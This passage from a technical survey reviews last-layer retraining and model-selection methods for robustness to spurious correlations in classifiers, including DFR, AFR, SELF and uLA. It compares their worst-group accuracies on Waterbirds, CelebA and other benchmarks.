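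## Deep Feature Reweighting: retraining only the last layer

ProME's final step, refitting the last layer, comes from Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. A classification network has many layers that turn an input into a list of numbers, its *features*, and a last layer that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. DFR keeps the features learned by ERM and replaces only the last layer. This can work only if the features contain information about the bird even when the network's answers follow the background.

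### Core features in a network that follows the shortcut

Kirichenko and colleagues tested for such information by removing the shortcut at test time. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
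|---|---:|---:|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained with no minority examples scored 38.4% on ordinary images but 94.0% on grey ones, almost as high as a network trained only on grey images. The results were similar when the researchers reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird became the shortcut.

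They also found that the network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a bird adds 2 to the waterbird score and a land background subtracts 3. The network would predict "landbird", but a last layer that ignored the background would classify the bird correctly.

Pretraining explains part of the Waterbirds result. The ResNet-50 had already learned features from ImageNet's more than one million labelled photographs. Training a new last layer on those features, with no ERM on Waterbirds, gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. When ERM started from random parameters instead, DFR reached only 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR worked well without pretraining. A network trained from scratch scored 39.8% on the worst group, and a new last layer raised this to 85.0%, so the network had learned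 about hair colour from CelebA itself.

The features a network learns get worse as the spurious correlation approaches 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to sort coloured digits into five classes. When the colour matched the class in 95% of the training images, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. When the colour matched in 99.5% of the images, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 80.4%.

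In another dataset, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The label depended on the vehicle, but the digit predicted it perfectly in training. A new last layer fitted to the ERM network's features recognised the vehicles only about as well as one fitted to the features of a network trained only on digits. ERM may therefore learn almost nothing about a difficult core feature when the spurious correlation is perfect.

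### The procedure

DFR needs a small set of examples with group labels, usually the validation set.

1. Train the network on the whole training set with ERM, without group labels.
2. Freeze all layers except the last. Run the held-out examples through the network and save their features, which are 2,048 numbers per image for a ResNet-50. Rescale each feature to mean zero and standard deviation one.
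3. Subsample the held-out examples by group, choosing at random which to keep.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to this balanced set by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples and average the resulting weights.

For two classes, with $y_i$ equal to 1 or −1 and $z_i$ for the features, step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

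The balanced set has $m = 532$ images on Waterbirds, 728 on CelebA and 3,678 sentence pairs on MultiNLI. With 2,048 features and only a few hundred images, logistic regression could overfit. The penalty on the absolute values of the weights counters this by setting many of them to zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only hyperparameter of the second stage. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on half of the validation set and scoring on the other half, then refitted on the whole set.

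They also stress that step 3 should discard examples rather than draw from each group equally often. Equal drawing gave only 67.7% on CelebA, but they also fitted the last layer differently in that comparison. LaBonte and colleagues later reached 87.0% on CelebA using equal drawing in their own version of DFR, so the other differences probably explain most of the gap.

Retraining more of the network on the same small set did not help. Replacing the last block of layers gave 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, and retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%.

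### Accuracy and cost

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, as reported by Kirichenko and colleagues. They used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and divided CivilComments into sixteen groups. SSA predicts missing group labels and then runs group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR, validation data | DFR, training data | DFR, minority groups withheld | SSA | Group DRO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
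| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

The standard version of DFR, which fits the last layer on validation data, improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 8.8 to 41.4 points. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MultiNLI and by 3.9 to 4.9 points on the other datasets.

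Once the features are on disk, the second stage takes minutes on one GPU to fit a last layer to 1.2 million images. DFR also works well when the first stage is badly tuned. One ERM model for Waterbirds, trained with a stronger penalty, had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 88.0%.

The two versions that use only training data show why the last layer needs examples that were not used to train the rest of the network. In the first, the network has already fitted the minority examples used to retrain the last layer. Their features therefore differ from those of new minority examples, and accuracy on CelebA is 7.6 points lower than with validation data. In the second, Kirichenko and colleagues withheld the minority groups from the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer. Accuracy on CelebA rose to 89.0%, although the network had learned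 its features without any images of blond men.

### Training on the validation set

DFR trains on the validation examples that *Just Train Twice* and group DRO use only for tuning, so it has extra training data as well as extra labels. On Waterbirds, the validation set has more than twice as many minority examples as the training set, and all of them are new to the network.

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on the balanced validation images alone. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about three points more than *Just Train Twice* on each. This suggests that DFR outperforms methods that use the validation set only to tune hyperparameters partly because it trains on those images.

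The version with withheld minority groups allows a fairer comparison with group DRO, because both train on the same examples and labels. Group DRO is ahead by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, 4.7 on MultiNLI and 3.4 on CivilComments, and the two are level on CelebA. Standard DFR is best compared with SSA, which also trains on the validation labels, and each does better on two datasets. DFR therefore roughly matches the best methods that use the same information, with much less computation.

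Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to improve the model, not just to tune it. This is sound advice for developers, but it doesn't make the published scores comparable.

### Weighting held-out examples by error

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) fits the last layer without group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, split the training set at random, using 80% for ERM and 20% for the last layer. The first model can be fully trained, since it still makes mistakes on minority examples that it has not seen. AFR gives each held-out example a weight

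$$\mu_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model assigned to the correct label and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in that class. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with a probability of 0.05 counts about 63 times as much as one from the same class with 0.99. On Waterbirds, this setting gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. A second penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

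AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments, better than *Just Train Twice* on the first three and slightly worse on the last. AFR took 6% longer than ERM on average, while *Just Train Twice* took 205% longer. Qiu and colleagues also tested AFR on chest X-rays from two sources, where the source is a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia. Worst-group accuracy rose from 4.4% to 56.0%, but average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 70.1%.

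AFR still needs group labels to tune $\gamma$, the penalty, and the stopping point, though very few may be enough. On Waterbirds, tuning with about five labelled validation images achieved nearly the full gain. DFR overfitted when trained on the same images and scored below ERM. With many labels, DFR outperformed AFR on CelebA.

On CelebA, no value of $\gamma$ balanced the groups. Blond women outnumber blond men so heavily that misclassified blond women take up much of the weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the best weights from the first model's predictions and the class label, but it couldn't balance the groups either. With true group-balanced weights, the same last layer reached 86%. The four-point gap is therefore due to a lack of group information in the predictions and class labels rather than to the weighting formula.

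### Balancing classes, and asking for fewer labels

LaBonte and colleagues asked how much of DFR's gain remains if the held-out set is balanced only by class. They retrained the last layer on half of the validation set and used four groups for CivilComments, so their scores are not comparable with the ones above. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
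|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-balanced ERM on all data | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| New last layer, balanced by class | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| SELF, disagreements | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| DFR, balanced by group | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Balancing by class nearly matches DFR on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On Waterbirds, this is largely because the validation set splits each class evenly between groups, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. The CivilComments validation set is not split this way, so its result is better evidence for class balancing.

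Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) reduces the number of class labels needed as well. It compares the fully trained network with a copy saved early in training and picks the held-out examples on which their predicted probabilities differ most. A person provides class labels for only those examples, and SELF finetunes the existing last layer on them. It used less than 3% of the held-out class labels, sometimes only 20 labels. However, LaBonte and colleagues used group labels from the other half of the validation set to choose how many examples to pick.

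The choice of examples may matter less than it seems. On CivilComments, SELF did slightly better with random examples than with disagreements. On CelebA, it did 3.7 points worse with random examples, but the standard deviation of that result was 6.4. The largest difference was 5.7 points, on MultiNLI.

Very few minority examples can produce most of the gain. In another test, LaBonte and colleagues kept the balanced set's size fixed but cut its worst-group examples to a quarter, which left 23 blond men among 368 faces on CelebA. Retraining the last layer still gave 67% of the full improvement over ERM, averaged over the four datasets.

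LaBonte et al. also described a "free lunch", a way to improve worst-group accuracy without group labels, even for tuning. They trained a network with class balancing on 95% of the training data, then retrained its last layer with class balancing on the other 5%. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data. It helped on every dataset except MultiNLI, where they suspect the network needed the held-out 5%. They could not explain the gain, since both parts of the data have the same group imbalance.

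In 2025, Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining the last layer on held-out data improves group robustness. They first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so a last layer fitted to fresh, uncollapsed features might rely less on the shortcut. But they found no collapse within the usual number of epochs. Group balance explained the results much better. A new last layer did not beat ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but it did much better when the held-out set was more balanced.

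They conclude that class balancing and AFR both work by making the groups more equal without using group labels. Retraining the last layer can also restore the benefit of class balancing when the original network was not optimally balanced. This fits the earlier finding that class reweighting loses its effect on CelebA and CivilComments if training continues too long, and it explains much of the free lunch.

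### Whether the features are good enough

DFR can only reweight the features a network has already learned. If a learned feature responds to both the core feature and the spurious attribute, reweighting cannot separate them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such features in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise skin cancer. In the training data, 46% of the benign lesions have a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. DFR used 240 validation images, 60 from each group. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

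| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the same group. After retraining, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose only to 77.7%.

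Le and colleagues then mapped which parts of each image contributed to the answer. DFR had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, and the maps showed the lesion contributing more, though the patch still contributed in some images. Some features with large weights responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but switched to the patch when there was one. They caution that such maps can be inaccurate and that results from one dataset may not generalise.

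The accuracies suggest that the data meant to remove the patch shortcut may have introduced another. A model that associates patches with benign lesions should do worse on malignant lesions with a patch, but with DFR a patch raises accuracy in both classes. No images of malignant lesions with patches existed, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto malignant lesions. In the 240 images, therefore, all patches on malignant lesions are pasted and all those on benign lesions are real. If the features distinguish pasted patches from real ones, the new last layer could have learned to use that difference to classify lesions.

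Results on ImageNet are stronger evidence that features can limit DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues report that when an object's shape and texture point to different classes, a standard ResNet-50 predicts the class that matches the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

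A related objection is that the network computes the core feature in an earlier layer but discards it before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore use features from all layers. Their method, H2T-DFR, first fits a linear classifier to them on group-balanced data, with a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features together. It then ranks the features by the size of their weights, keeps the top few per cent and fits a final classifier to those.

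Over five runs with a ResNet-50, H2T-DFR raised worst-group accuracy compared with DFR from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a skin-image dataset, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. This is weak evidence that the last layer is missing core features. The gain on HAM10000 is smaller than the 2.6-point standard deviation of DFR's result, and the CelebA score is about the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from the last layer alone. H2T-DFR also has more hyperparameters to tune. Most of the features it selected came from the later layers, so the earlier ones seem to add little.

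Other results suggest that ERM learns features as good as those of specialised methods on the standard datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues, which found ERM's features highly competitive with those learned by group DRO. On Waterbirds, ProME's penalties brought no benefit once the last layer was refitted.

Work from 2026 locates some of the remaining errors between the features and the final answer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* shows that the fitting of the last layer has its own preference for shortcuts. The squared length of the parameter vector, which the maximum-margin classifier minimises, can be written as

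$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction $k$ and $v_k$ is the weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. If the background varies 25 times as much as the bird, relying on it costs one twenty-fifth as much. Whitening removes this advantage by giving every direction the same variance and removing the correlations between features. DFR's usual rescaling leaves those correlations in place.

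In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and a spurious feature at five times the scale of the core feature, whitening gave almost perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. The paper also reports that whitening can improve DFR on real data. Whitening needs no group labels, but estimating the variances is difficult when features outnumber examples, as they do in DFR's balanced image sets.

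*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) changes the step just before the last layer. A ResNet-50 computes each feature at many positions in the image and then averages over them, which can merge a response to the lesion with a response to the patch. The method replaces this average with learned weights for the positions, so it can emphasise one region and suppress another. It doesn't require the core and spurious regions to be completely separate. The paper reports improvements on all its datasets, often beyond the strongest methods that use group labels. The method addresses the mixed features that Le and colleagues found, but it can't recover a core feature that the network never learned.

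## Choosing a model with and without minority-group labels in the validation data

Researchers usually use group-labelled validation data to choose the hyperparameters and stopping point, even for methods that train without group labels. Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on these choices.

### What tuning for average accuracy costs

Each combination of hyperparameters and stopping epoch gives a different model. Rare groups hardly affect average accuracy, which is the obvious criterion for choosing among these models without group labels. For example, if a new setting raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.6% to 86.7%, average accuracy weighted by the training proportions would rise by 0.16 points. Losing a quarter of a point on landbirds on land would more than cancel that gain.

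Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice, once by average accuracy and once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
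| *Just Train Twice* (JTT) | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned for average accuracy, JTT did about as well as the ERM models that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings, which scored 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Nearly all of JTT's benefit therefore depended on group labels in the validation data. Learning from Failure did much worse than those ERM models on both datasets.

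Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually selected longer training and weaker penalties on large parameters. The experiments with group DRO showed that extra weight on rare examples loses its effect under these conditions.

Idrissi and colleagues ran a similar test on all seven methods they compared. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four standard datasets. The last column is calculated from the other two.

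| Method | Tuned for worst group | Loss when tuned for average | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 73.5 | 15.6 | 57.9 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 19.7 | 54.4 |
| Reweighting by class | 76.2 | 13.1 | 63.1 |
| Subsampling by class | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.2 |
| Reweighting by group | 78.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 |
| Subsampling by group | 78.8 | 10.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 |

The ranking of methods also changes, with JTT dropping below ERM and subsampling by group overtaking group DRO. Subsampling by group loses the least accuracy, probably because its accuracy stays fairly stable during long training, so a poorly chosen stopping point does less harm.

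Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. Class reweighting with a group-labelled validation set reached 76.2%, whereas the best method with group labels only in training reached 68.4%. Having labels only in training is somewhat artificial, though, because a developer could set aside part of the labelled training set for validation. In practice, a developer who can obtain only a few group labels should use them for validation data.

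### Why ERM scores differ between papers

ERM lost 15.6 points in this test, so model selection also changes the baseline against which papers measure their gains. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for five ERM results, all obtained with a ResNet-50.

| Source | Settings tried | Basis for the choice | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard | one, trained to convergence | none | 60.0 | 41.1 |
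| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned | several penalties and stopping points | validation set | 63.7 | 47.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | three pairs of learning rate and penalty | worst-group accuracy | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 random combinations | worst-class accuracy | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 random combinations | worst-group accuracy | 85.5 | 79.7 |

The results range over 25.5 points on Waterbirds and 38.6 on CelebA, although the method is nominally the same.

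Stronger regularisation does not explain the first large increase on Waterbirds. The best of the three pairs that Liu and colleagues tried had a penalty of 0.0001, the same as in the standard model of Sagawa and colleagues. However, Liu and colleagues chose the best epoch and used batches of 64 images instead of 128. These differences may have contributed to the increase, as may chance.

Idrissi and colleagues searched much more widely. They tried batch sizes from 2 to 128, five penalties and three learning rates, and they trained for 360 epochs on Waterbirds. With 50 combinations and 360 epochs, they had up to 18,000 candidates to choose from. The selected model used batches of four images and stopped after about 257 epochs. Small batches make each update noisier, which can act as regularisation, but they didn't test batch size separately. Even the fifth-best combination scored only 79.4%,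 so a smaller search could easily have produced a much weaker baseline.

On CelebA, their best ERM model used a learning rate of 0.0001 and a penalty of 0.1. Liu and colleagues tried each of these values, but not in combination.

The training data can also differ. LaBonte and colleagues report 81.9% on Waterbirds for ERM with class balancing, but they added half of the validation set to the training data, which more than doubled the number of training images of waterbirds on land.

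These differences affect how much a new method appears to improve on ERM. JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds is 26.7 points above the lowest ERM result in the table but only 1.2 points above the highest. A fair comparison therefore needs an ERM baseline with the same validation labels and a hyperparameter search of similar size.

### How many minority examples are enough

The standard Waterbirds validation set makes tuning unusually easy because 11.1% of its images show waterbirds on land, compared with 1.2% of training images. If it had the same proportions as the training set, it would have about 14 such images instead of 133.

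If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy on $n$ examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 87%, the standard error is 2.9 points with 133 images, 9.3 with 13 and 12.7 with seven.

Liu and colleagues tested how much this noise matters by tuning JTT on smaller validation sets. The table also lists the expected number of examples in the rarest group if the smaller sets keep the original proportions.

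| Size of validation set | Waterbirds on land | JTT on Waterbirds | Blond men | JTT on CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 133 | 86.7 | 182 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 27 | 84.0 | 36 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 13 | 86.9 | 18 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 7 | 76.0 | 9 | 82.2 |

The original paper's caption attributes the drop at one twentieth of the validation data to CelebA, but the drop is in the Waterbirds results. On CelebA, about nine blond men were enough to choose a model, although an accuracy estimated from nine examples has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

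This is less surprising than it looks, because model selection only requires ranking the models correctly. Suppose two models have worst-group accuracies of 87% and 73%, and their errors are independent. On seven images, the worse model scores higher about 15% of the time and ties about 22% of the time. On 133 images, it scores higher in only about 1 in 500 comparisons. Real models tend to fail on some of the same images, which makes the ranking even more reliable.

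The number of candidate models also matters. JTT's score on CelebA was the same at three validation-set sizes, which suggests that the researchers chose the same setting each time from a short list. If they had compared thousands of models, some poor ones would probably have scored well on nine faces by luck. Luck also affected the Waterbirds results, where a tenth of the validation set gave a better model than a fifth.

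As with automatic feature reweighting, very few group labels seem to be enough to tune SELF. LaBonte and colleagues report that it is robust when they tune it with 1% of the usual group labels. On Waterbirds, that would be about six images, probably with no more than one or two waterbirds on land. So few images can't reliably identify the best setting, so most of the settings they tried probably work about equally well.

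### Worst-class accuracy

A developer with no group labels can still compute the accuracy on each class. Yang and colleagues tested this option in SubpopBench, their benchmark for subpopulation shift. They recorded validation scores throughout the training of many models, applied different stopping rules, and compared the worst-group test accuracy at each chosen point with the accuracy at the best possible point. The table shows how far each rule fell short of the best point, in percentage points, on average across six datasets (excluding Waterbirds) and on CelebA alone.

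| Stop at | Average loss | Loss on CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Highest worst-class F1 score | 5.1 | 13.4 |
| Highest area under the ROC curve | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and the area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks examples of one class above those of another.

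Stopping training at the highest worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points on average, compared with 15.0 for stopping at the highest overall accuracy. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the losses were 0.4 and 30.9 points. This experiment tested only the choice of when to stop training. In a separate comparison that also involved choosing hyperparameters, Yang and colleagues found that using worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy lost less than two points on average.

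Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy doesn't guarantee that JTT will do well. Yang and colleagues used this criterion and report 71.2% for JTT on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA, far below the 86.7% and 81.1% that Liu and colleagues report. The two teams also searched different settings, so the criterion may account for only part of the difference.

Worst-class accuracy works when a class and its worst group do badly together. The accuracy on class $y$ is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups:

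$$\text{Acc}_y = \sum_a \frac{n_{y,a}}{n_y}\,\text{Acc}_{y,a},$$

where $n_{y,a}$ is the number of validation examples with label $y$ and attribute $a$, and $n_y$ is the size of the class. If a rare group makes up 5% of its class, a 20-point improvement in that group raises class accuracy by only one point.

On CelebA, selecting by worst-class accuracy can favour a model that fails on an entire group. Women make up 94.3% of the blond faces in the training set and 94.0% of those in the validation set. A model that recognises every blond woman but no blond men would therefore score 94.0% on the blond class in validation, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. A model that recognises 90% of each group would score 90% on that class. If both models did well on the non-blond class, worst-class accuracy would favour the first.

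Actual models are rarely so extreme. Only 15% of the faces in CelebA are blond, so an ERM model tends to miss blond people of both sexes. A change that makes the model predict "blond" more often can help both groups, which probably explains why the average loss on CelebA was only 5.0 points. But the standard deviation was 6.3 points, so the loss was much larger for some models.

Waterbirds has the opposite problem, since its validation set makes selection by worst-class accuracy look better than it would be in practice. Half of the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, compared with 5% in the training set. For the ERM model of Liu and colleagues, the group accuracies imply a worst-class accuracy of about 84% with the validation proportions but 95% with the training proportions. The even split therefore gives a developer information about the minority groups even without group labels.

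### A biased model in place of group labels

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, replace the missing group labels with the predictions of a model that relies on the shortcut. If this biased model calls a waterbird a landbird, the picture probably has a land background. They divide the validation set by the true label $y$ and the biased model's prediction $b$, which gives four subsets $S_{y,b}$ for a task with two classes. A candidate model $f$ then receives the score

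$$\min_{y,b}\; \frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|} \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S_{y,b}} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

which is its accuracy on the worst subset. For tasks with many classes, they use the average over the subsets instead.

The biased model has to make mistakes on the validation data. If it classified everything correctly, the only subsets would be the classes, and the criterion would be the same as worst-class accuracy. To prevent this, Tsirigotis and colleagues keep the biased model simple. They train a network without labels, by having it match altered copies of the same image, and then fit a linear classifier to its features. For Waterbirds, they start from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead.

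They also use the biased model in training, in a method called uLA (unsupervised logit adjustment). A network $h$ gives each class a score $h(x)_y$, and training uses the probabilities

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(h(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid b)\big),$$

where $\hat p(y \mid b)$ estimates how often label $y$ occurs in the training data when the biased model predicts $b$, and $\eta$ controls the strength of the adjustment.

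Suppose 95% of the images that the biased model labels "waterbird" do show waterbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the adjustment favours "waterbird" by $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ for each of these images. To classify the landbirds among them correctly, the network has to overcome this difference using features of the bird itself. For the waterbirds, the adjustment already strongly favours the correct label, so learning the shortcut does less to reduce the training loss. After training, the developer drops the adjustment and uses only $h$.

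The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets, for uLA and four other methods. Logit correction (LC) trains a biased network alongside the main one. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that a trained model relies on most, then continues training. An earlier method by Bardenhagen and colleagues uses networks stopped early in training as the biased model for validation.

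| Method | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LC | yes | 90.5 (1.1) | 88.1 (0.8) |
| JTT | yes | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| uLA | no | 86.1 (1.5) | 86.5 (3.7) |
| MaskTune | no | 86.4 (1.9) | 78.0 (1.2) |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | no | 78.5 | 78.9 |

Without any group labels, uLA nearly matched JTT on Waterbirds and beat it by 5.4 points on CelebA. It trailed LC by 4.4 points on Waterbirds and 1.6 points on CelebA. Its average accuracy on CelebA was 93.9%, only 1.7 points below that of Liu and colleagues' ERM model.

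The original table lists ERM results of 72.6% and 47.2% as using no validation group labels, but these come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned ERM by worst-group accuracy, which requires those labels. ERM tuned without them would probably do worse, so the comparison may understate the gain from uLA. The same table includes an ERM result of 86.7% on Waterbirds with validation group labels, which is higher than uLA's.

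None of these results isolates the effect of the selection criterion, because uLA also changes the training. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the criterion more directly on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which the type of image corruption matches the class in 99% of the training data. They trained models with many random settings and measured the correlation between the criterion and test accuracy averaged over the groups. It was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) when they pretrained the biased model without labels and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) when they trained it entirely with labels. The intervals overlap slightly. A correlation of 0.82 makes the criterion useful, but the paper doesn't report how much accuracy a developer would lose by using it in place of true group labels.

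On the same dataset, uLA reached 62.5%, compared with 38.3% for group DRO and 25.8% for ERM. Ordinary training from the same pretrained network brought little improvement, so pretraining alone doesn't seem to explain the gain.

The criterion assumes that the biased model's mistakes follow the spurious attribute. JTT's error set on CelebA suggests this link can be weak. Only about 11% of the blond faces in that set were men, compared with 6% of all blond faces in the training data. If the biased model made similar mistakes, the subset meant to represent blond men would consist mostly of blond women. uLA's high score on CelebA suggests either that its biased model made more informative mistakes or that hard-to-classify blond women are a reasonable substitute for blond men.

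Group labels can't help with model selection if the validation set has no examples of a group. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested such a case with photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects. The task was to recognise the object's shape, but some combinations of shape and colour were missing from both the training and validation sets. When half of the test images showed combinations seen in training, ERM scored 47.7%, group DRO 46.0% and uLA 80.5%. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's improvement mainly to pretraining, since their biased model did not identify the colours well in this task.

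### Selection in methods from 2026

Recent methods that don't use group labels still make assumptions about how the shortcut appears in the data. *SAGE* clusters the training images by their features in a pretrained network and trains an image generator to produce new examples of each cluster. It then builds a validation set with the same number of synthetic images for each distinct cluster and refits the classifier's last layer on it. This synthetic set replaces the labelled validation data that deep feature reweighting needs for fitting.

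The approach assumes that images with the same spurious attribute tend to fall into the same cluster. According to the paper, some small clusters may reflect pose or lighting instead. Balancing the clusters would then do little to balance the groups.

*SAGE* reaches a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, close to methods that use group labels. It claims to beat the best earlier methods that don't use group labels by up to 7.7 points. That figure is its lead over MaskTune on CelebA, but uLA had already reached 86.5% there in 2023, although with much more variation between runs.

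For JTT tuned without group labels in the validation data, the paper still relies on the 2021 experiment and lists a worst-group accuracy of 40.6% and an average accuracy of 88.0% on CelebA. The 88.0% comes from a different model, the JTT model tuned with group labels.

ProME needs group-labelled validation data throughout its second stage. Wang and colleagues argue that choosing a network by its worst-group accuracy before refitting the last layer can discard one with better features. They therefore save the network at several points during training, refit the last layer of each version on group-balanced validation data, and choose the version with the highest worst-group accuracy after refitting.

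This makes sense for any method that refits the last layer. But after choosing the penalty by cross-validation, they refit each last layer on the full validation set and rank the versions by accuracy on that same set. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while the Waterbirds validation set has only 1,199 images, so several versions could fit the validation data almost perfectly and still differ in accuracy on new images. Ranking them by accuracy on the held-out folds during cross-validation would avoid this without requiring more labels.

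In results that Wang and colleagues collected from different papers, XRM had a higher average than JTT, although XRM infers the groups even for validation. This suggests that inferred groups can sometimes replace true ones for model selection.

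## SubpopBench: twenty algorithms on twelve datasets

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each team searched different settings. Yang and colleagues ran 20 algorithms under one protocol on the 12 datasets of their 2023 benchmark, SubpopBench, training over 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of hyperparameters, then retrained the algorithm with the best combination using three random seeds. The published scores are averages over the three runs.

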